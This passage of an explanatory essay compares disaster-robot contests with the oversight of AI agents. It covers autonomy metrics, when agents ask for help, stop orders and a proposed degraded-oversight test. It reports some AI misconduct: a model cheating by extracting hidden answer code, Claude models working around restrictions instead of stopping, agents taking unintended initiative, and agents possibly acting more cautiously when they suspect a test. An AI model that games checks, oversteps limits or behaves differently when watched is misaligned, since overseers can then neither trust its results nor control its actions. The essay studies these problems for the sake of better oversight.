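Company Y's cars needed rescuing three times as often as Company X's, but the published measure makes Company Y look five times as good. The measure also gives Company X a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer, which would make its tests more dangerous. Either company could improve its figure by driving on emptier roads, a problem that ALFUS addresses with its rating for environmental complexity.

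Industry executives made similar objections. Kyle Vogt of Cruise, which was then testing robotaxis in San Francisco, told Claims Journal (2020) that reviewing large amounts of raw video could better explain why drivers took over. The executives were right on this point, although their companies had an interest in discrediting a public ranking.

The state has since abandoned the measure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on April 28, 2026, some of which took effect immediately. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026)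 lists what companies must report instead:

- **System failures:** each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations:** each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking:** during testing, each sharp slowdown on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.
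- **Distance:** the total miles traveled.

The reports on immobilizations come closest to measuring reliance on oversight because they record what happened while help was missing. They must include how long the car stood still before a person moved it, what the company tried first, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The old reports covered only vehicles under testing permits. The new reports on immobilizations and system failures also cover commercial service, where a car is most likely to have no driver.

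The narrower definition of a system failure leaves some cases unclear. If a test driver brakes because the software misjudged a cyclist while all its parts were working, the company may have to decide whether that was a malfunction. A robotaxi can also fail without stopping or handing over control. Later in 2026, the department barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Even a perfect count of takeovers would miss such incidents, because nobody is at the wheel to take over.

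### Did the robot ask at the right moment?

A supervisor can look after many robots if each one asks for help when it needs it and otherwise stays quiet. Two CERBERUS robots failed to do this. One sent 30 gas reports within five minutes, and the other was stuck behind a barrier and could not report it.

Two percentages would describe how well a robot judges when to ask for help. Suppose a robot needs help ten times during a run and asks eight times, but only six of those requests are necessary. Then 75% of its requests were necessary, and it asked in 60% of the cases where it needed help. A robot could raise the second percentage to 100% by asking constantly, but that would lower the first.

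ALFUS includes a scale for this ability. At the bottom, people decide what the robot should communicate. In the middle, the robot sorts its information by importance or asks its operator to approve an action. At the top, it finds the right person and negotiates with them. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) proposed measures for robots' assessments of their own ability to do a task, made before, during or after the attempt. A robot that can make such assessments could warn its operator that it might fail before it steps onto the rubble.

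Software that chooses which robot the operator should look at can make matters worse if it ranks the robots badly. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a robot with a broken wheel. If the software treats lack of progress as a sign of need, it will keep sending the operator to a robot that nobody can fix.

To score requests for help fairly, judges would have to decide when each robot had really needed help, which would be slow and open to dispute with 23 different robots. At the Finals, such scores would also have shown little, because the operators were watching all the time and a robot had no reason to ask. Organizers could avoid most of the disputes by creating the need themselves, for example by locking a door that the robot expects to open and timing how long the robot takes to report the problem.

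### What did it break while nobody was watching?

Under most of the rules, a robot that stopped safely and a robot that drove into a wall both scored zero for the task. The difference is crucial to anyone deciding whether to leave a robot alone. Suppose two robots each complete 65 of 100 tasks without supervision. The first stops and waits in the remaining 35, while the second stops in 25 and damages something in 10. They get the same score, and their P falls by the same amount when the operators leave.

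A test that ends when a vehicle stops can record a safe response even if the vehicle then moves again and hurts someone. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California State Assembly, the car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

The contests did penalize some kinds of damage. A robot that moved a barrier during the drive at the Finals earned no point for the task, and false casualty reports lowered scores in the Triage Challenge. Organizers cannot do much more with real hazards, because they have to protect spectators, staff and expensive machines. They can use props, such as a glass panel beside the valve or a dummy in a corridor, and subtract points for touching them. If the penalty is too large, however, teams will program their robots to stand still whenever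 they are unsure, which would make the robots less useful in a disaster.

### How much was luck?

The Finals counted the better of two runs, while the Subterranean and Triage finals were each decided by one run. Suppose one robot finishes the course in 80% of its attempts and another in 50%. If each gets a single run, the more reliable robot does better 40% of the time, they tie 50% of the time, and the less reliable one does better 10% of the time. If the better of two runs counts, their chances of finishing at least once are 96% and 75%, assuming the runs are independent. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21 because a robot that fails one run and finishes the other gets the same credit as one that finishes both.

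With so few runs, nobody could have estimated how P changes with b and h. A full study might use three link settings, three levels of help and ten repetitions of a one-hour course. That would take 90 hours per team, or 2,070 hours for the 23 teams at the Finals. Robots break, staff have to rebuild the course after every run, and few spectators would watch so many attempts. DARPA wanted to draw public attention to disaster robots, and a race with one winner does that better than a table of averages.

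A much smaller test would still have been useful. Link quality hardly matters without operator input for a task like turning a valve, so three conditions are enough: full help over a good link, full help over a poor link, and no help. Five attempts at a five-minute task in each condition would take 75 minutes per team and about 29 hours for all 23 teams, not counting setup. The two one-hour runs per team at the Finals took up to 46 hours in total. Five attempts give only a rough estimate, since a robot with an 80% success rate would succeed on all five about a third of the time. But they would usually distinguish a system that loses 60 points without its operators from one that loses 10.

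## What do the contests teach about AI agents and oversight?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. It might search a company's files, write a program, run it and email the result. A person gives it the task and may approve some of its steps, answer its questions or stop it. Robots and their operators in the contests divided the work in much the same way. In both cases, it is hard to tell from a finished task who contributed what.

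Software tasks are far easier to repeat than a disaster course. The 23 teams at the 2015 Finals had at most 46 runs between them, whereas *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20,160 runs by AI agents. Researchers can therefore vary the amount of human help in ways that DARPA could not, and some have begun to do so.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents without any help during the run. Its best-known measure is the task-completion time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers calculate it:

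1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, generally with the same instructions as the agents. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

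The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long it can work alone, and agents typically finish several times faster than people. Results also vary a lot around the average. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor would want to know in advance which of these groups a task belonged to.

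Long tasks are hard to calibrate. METR's (2026) January version of the test had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of these. By May, METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

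These tasks came with complete instructions and a clear test of success, so an agent seldom had reason to ask anything. People gave much of their help by writing the task. The November update also included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, the best recent models came much closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier.

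Companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons at 80% reliability with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a different index. But OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

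A scoring decision can change a horizon almost as much. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A milder version of this scoring question had arisen at the Trials, when TRACLabs earned a point by driving its robot into the planks it was supposed to remove.

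### Tests in which an agent can ask

Researchers can measure the value of asking questions by removing information from a task and letting the agent ask for it. In *LHAW* (2026), a second program plays the user and takes the agent's questions during the task. It answers only questions about the missing information and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment.

LHAW tested agents on the same incomplete tasks with and without this simulated user. It recorded how often agents asked questions, how many they asked and how much each one improved the result. Access to the user helped more when two pieces of information were missing than when one was. None of the robot contests included this kind of comparison.

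Many agents don't ask questions even when they can. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 100 sessions per model on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three are now old models. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came about halfway through their work on average, and they could have built a lot on a wrong guess by then.

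Some gaps in instructions are harmless, so a fair test needs to include tasks for which the agent should not ask questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) labels each task by whether its instructions are complete or deliberately incomplete. If an agent asks about an incomplete task, it receives the full instructions and continues. Researchers can use the labels to calculate how many of an agent's requests were necessary and how often it asked when it needed to. A deliberately locked door would allow similar measurements with a robot.

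In AM-Bench, agents could ask questions but got no answers. Huang and colleagues wrote one complete and six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting a folder's access rights. They combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and information and carry out its actions. Each combination attempted every version three times, with a limit of 300 seconds per run.

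The researchers scored completion separately from compliance, which meant respecting the task's restrictions, such as a ban on using certain credentials:

| What the instructions left unclear or omitted | Average change from complete instructions |
|---|---|
| The goal | Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points |
| The context, such as which data to use | Agents processed 66,600 more tokens (short pieces of text), without succeeding more often |
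| The restrictions | Completion fell by 2.1 percentage points and compliance by 73.0 |

If the researchers had counted only finished tasks, as DARPA did at the Finals, unclear restrictions would have appeared almost harmless. The drop in compliance makes the agents look somewhat more careless than they were, because a human contractor would also break some rules that nobody had mentioned. The drop in completion after an unclear goal doesn't only reflect failures, since it includes agents that sensibly stopped and waited for an answer.

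Huang and colleagues also estimated what answers would have been worth. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain is

share of runs with a question × (success with complete instructions − actual success),

where both success rates refer to the runs with a question. If an agent asks in 40% of its runs, and those runs would succeed 70% of the time instead of 10%, answers would raise its overall success rate by 0.4 × 60, or 24 percentage points. The researchers found that answers would mostly rescue unfinished work and would prevent few of the broken restrictions. An agent that has no reason to suspect a rule is unlikely to ask about it.

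How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Similarly, a team's result in the robot contests depended on its operator's display as well as its robot.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise agents at work. The company analyzed sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and about a million actions by agents that customers built on its models.

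In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Turn length resembles a robot's neglect time, and speed distorts both. When a coding agent gets faster, its turns get shorter even though it has improved. A long turn can also mean that the agent didn't ask a question it should have asked.

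By default, users of Claude Code have to approve every action. New users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions. Neither these records nor the Triage Challenge's clock measured how long a person watched without touching anything.

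A simple count of interruptions is misleading because users interrupt agents for different reasons. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in at least 19%, users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. California's old disengagement reports also mixed necessary and unnecessary takeovers.

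Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and it stopped to request approval in 11% of cases. These figures suggest that Claude Code has some sense of when a task is difficult, but Anthropic acknowledged that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

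Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the agent would have done with no interventions, and the staff may have learned to give it better instructions.

Other agents also operated with a good deal of supervision. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. About 0.8% of all actions, or roughly 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. The company used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic may also have missed some human involvement, because it couldn't see whether customers reviewed an agent's work later.

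### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined autonomy by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | How the user takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
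| 4 | Approver | Approves risky steps and helps when the agent fails |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

An operator who placed every footstep on the tilted blocks in 2015 worked at the first level. The driverless cars of the 2007 Urban Challenge, which DARPA could stop but nobody could steer, were at the fifth. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to one with ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank designed for undersea teleoperation.

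The levels are useful for deciding how a product should involve its users. They don't measure how well the product works, because a developer can remove every user control except the off switch from a bad agent and call it level 5. Other scales mix independence with versatility. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one in which a system moves from "restricted" to "partial" autonomy by automating a range of tasks instead of a single task.

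### Succeeding, asking and stopping

People can mean at least three abilities when they call an agent autonomous. It may succeed without help, recognize when it needs help and ask for it, or stop when someone tells it to. The third is an ability to accept control, so a high score for independence can conceal its absence. The existing methods cover these abilities unevenly:

| Method | Success without help | Asking when necessary | Stopping when told |
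|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Measured on well-specified tasks | Not measured | Not measured |
| *LHAW* | Measured on incomplete tasks | Measured | Not measured |
| *AM-Bench* | Measured, together with compliance | Measured, but nobody answers | Not measured |
| Anthropic's usage study | Inferred from sessions with people | Counted, without checking whether the questions were necessary | Interruptions counted |
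| Feng and colleagues' levels | Not measured | Part of the definition | Off switch required at level 5 |

The abilities can also work against each other. An agent that asks a sensible question and waits will finish fewer tasks when nobody replies. An agent that is good at getting past obstacles, such as a missing file or a broken program, may also try to get past a refusal.

Stopping has received the least attention in this work. Feng and colleagues left open what should happen after someone presses the off switch. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database might leave it unusable, just as a robot driver that stops steering is dangerous if the car keeps rolling. Anthropic has described incidents in which its models were "overeager" and took initiative the user had not intended. In such cases, an agent needs to recognize the limits of its instructions before anyone has time to press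 a switch.

### A degraded-oversight test

DARPA weakened the link between robot and operator. A test for AI agents could weaken the supervision directly, by giving the same agent the same tasks under four conditions:

- **Instant:** a supervisor answers every question and request for approval within seconds.
- **Delayed:** every answer takes an hour.
- **Rationed:** the supervisor answers only 20 requests per 100 tasks.
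- **Absent:** nobody answers.

The testers would record which tasks the agent completed correctly, what harmful actions it took and what questions it asked. They would run it on an isolated copy of an office network and plant hazards there, such as an old-looking file that another department still needs. A program could play the supervisor so that every agent received equally good answers. LHAW already compares runs with and without someone to ask, and AM-Bench records what agents do when their questions go unanswered. The delayed and rationed conditions would cover the more common case of a busy supervisor.

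A hypothetical set of 100 tasks shows what such a test could reveal. Sixty tasks are routine, and another 30 lack a fact that only the supervisor knows. An agent that guesses the missing fact will be right 40% of the time. In the last ten, the obvious next step would destroy someone else's work, but the supervisor knows a safe alternative. In the delayed condition, ten of the 30 tasks with a missing fact are due before the supervisor's answer arrives.

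Three agents can do the routine tasks perfectly. Agent A asks whenever a fact is missing or a step is dangerous, and waits as long as it takes for an answer. Agent B never asks. Agent C asks in the same cases as A, but if it can't get an answer in time, it guesses if a mistake would do little harm and skips the dangerous steps. When the number of answers is limited, A and C use ten on dangerous steps and ten on missing facts.

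| Supervision | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 100 correct, 0 harmful, 40 questions | 72 correct, 10 harmful, 0 questions | 100 correct, 0 harmful, 40 questions |
| Delayed | 90 correct, 0 harmful, 40 questions | 72 correct, 10 harmful, 0 questions | 94 correct, 0 harmful, 40 questions |
| Rationed | 80 correct, 0 harmful, 20 questions | 72 correct, 10 harmful, 0 questions | 88 correct, 0 harmful, 20 questions |
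| Absent | 60 correct, 0 harmful, 40 questions | 72 correct, 10 harmful, 0 questions | 72 correct, 0 harmful, 40 questions |

A and C look identical when the supervisor answers instantly, and only weaker supervision shows that C copes better. Without a supervisor, B and C get the same number of tasks right and differ only in how many harmful actions they take. B's results don't change as supervision gets weaker, because it never gave the supervisor a chance to help. A measure based only on the drop in results would still rank B as the least reliant on oversight.

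The testers would need separate runs to check whether an agent stops. They could send a stop order at a random moment, count the actions that follow and inspect what the agent left behind. If the order takes a minute to arrive, an agent that acts every five seconds will act 12 more times before receiving it.

In some runs, evaluators should also tell the agent that its supervisor is unavailable, and in others they should remove supervision without saying so. At the Finals, unplanned blackouts still caught out robot teams that had prepared for the planned ones. Similarly, an agent that behaves well after reading "your supervisor is away today" may behave differently when a promised answer never comes.

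### What carries over from the robots

Hidden human help is at least as common with AI agents as it was with robots. An operator had often marked a valve in a scan before the robot turned it. With an agent that fixes a program, someone may have already described the fault, chosen the relevant files and written an automatic check. All of this can happen before the timer starts. Researchers can find out how much this help contributes by removing one part at a time, as AM-Bench did with goals, context and restrictions.

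The lesson about rehearsal also applies to AI agents. Robot teams practiced on copies of the course, and AI developers train models on many tasks that software can check automatically, the kind benchmarks tend to contain. This training may explain part of the gap between METR's results and the data from OpenAI and Google, but probably not all of it, because real work also tends to be messier and to require knowledge of earlier decisions.

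AI agents can also lose contact with their supervisors, such as when a supervisor goes to lunch, a message fails to arrive, or one person has too many agents to look after. An agent that waits forever for an approval is as stuck as the CERBERUS robot behind its barrier, except that it may be able to work on another task.

### What is different about software

A robot that received no commands usually stood still, because it could do little else. An AI agent that asks a question and gets no answer can often continue, and may take the step it asked about. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude models had worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Testers in 2015 mainly asked whether a robot could keep working during a blackout, but testers of AI agents also have to ask whether the agent should keep working.

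High success with an absent supervisor could mean that the agent needed no help or that it ignored a limit. At the Finals, officials could see whether a robot knocked over a barrier. With software, testers need complete records of the agent's actions, and they have to decide beforehand which actions count as violations. METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20 because of that decision.

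An agent may also suspect that it is being tested. CHIMP could not change its behavior for an audience, but a language model can find clues in its instructions, its files or the fictional company it is supposed to work for. If it then acts more cautiously, the test will underestimate the harm it would do unsupervised. Realistic tasks reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Testers can compare the results with records from ordinary use, where an agent has less reason to expect a test, but no one should withdraw supervision from dangerous tasks just to observe how the agent behaves.

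Tests of software agents are much easier to repeat than robotics contests. With four conditions, 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, the test sketched above would take 4,000 runs, about a fifth of the number in AM-Bench. Researchers could also copy the state of a run just before the agent asks for help, then continue one copy with an answer and another without. They couldn't do this with a robot, because they couldn't put it back on the rubble in exactly the same position with the same wear on its motors.

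Many runs are especially useful for estimating how often rare accidents happen. If an agent does nothing harmful in 100 independent runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit falls to about 0.1%. These limits apply to the agent's future work only if the test tasks resemble it. Running the same 48 tasks thousands of times gives precise results for those tasks but much weaker evidence about others.

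### Does rewarding fewer interventions teach agents not to ask?

A bonus for working without help could make oversight worse. If developers train agents to need fewer interventions, the easiest way for an agent to improve may be to stop asking questions. Agent B, which asked none, would win such a bonus despite taking ten harmful actions. The problem is more serious for AI agents than it was in the Triage Challenge, because developers can train an agent on its score many thousands of times.

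But an agent can ask fewer questions for good reasons. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model, CLARITI, to ask about missing information in software tasks, and rewarded questions that were relevant and that the user could answer. CLARITI matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The test used a simulated user and allowed questions only before the work began, so it doesn't show whether an agent would ask at the right moment during a long task.

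A sensible score would compare the loss from asking with the loss from a mistake. If a question takes two minutes of a supervisor's time and a wrong guess causes an hour of rework, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2 ÷ 60, or about 3%. If the agent also has to wait half an hour for the answer and can do nothing else, asking takes 32 minutes, and the threshold rises to about 53%. An agent should therefore ask fewer minor questions when supervision is slow. For an irreversible action, the possible loss can be so large that the agent should ask and wait regardless of the delay.

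This requires the agent to estimate its own chance of being wrong, which is difficult. Anthropic considers getting agents to pursue the goals their users intend one of the field's harder unsolved problems, and knowing when to stop and ask is part of it. Until agents can reliably tell when to stop and ask, requiring approval for every action looks safer.

Under such a rule, people may stop reading what they approve. A later study by Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At one request per minute, that would mean 1,200 approvals a week. In the company's sample of actions by customers' agents, 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, about ten of the 1,200 approvals would be for irreversible actions. A person who approved every request would almost always be right but would miss all ten.

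Feng and colleagues listed "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents at level 4. Anthropic argued that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its usage data show that people grant more freedom with experience, but this is not evidence that their earlier approvals were careless. Claude Code now has a mode in which other AI models screen actions and block those that look dangerous. This reduces the number of approval requests, but it makes safety depend on the screening models, which can also make mistakes.

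Testers could measure how carefully supervisors approve requests by mixing known harmful requests into the ordinary ones. If a supervisor judges 20 requests in an hour, two of them harmful, and refuses both, the approval process works at that rate. If the same person judges 200 requests in an hour, 20 of them harmful, and refuses only eight, the other 12 go ahead with human approval.
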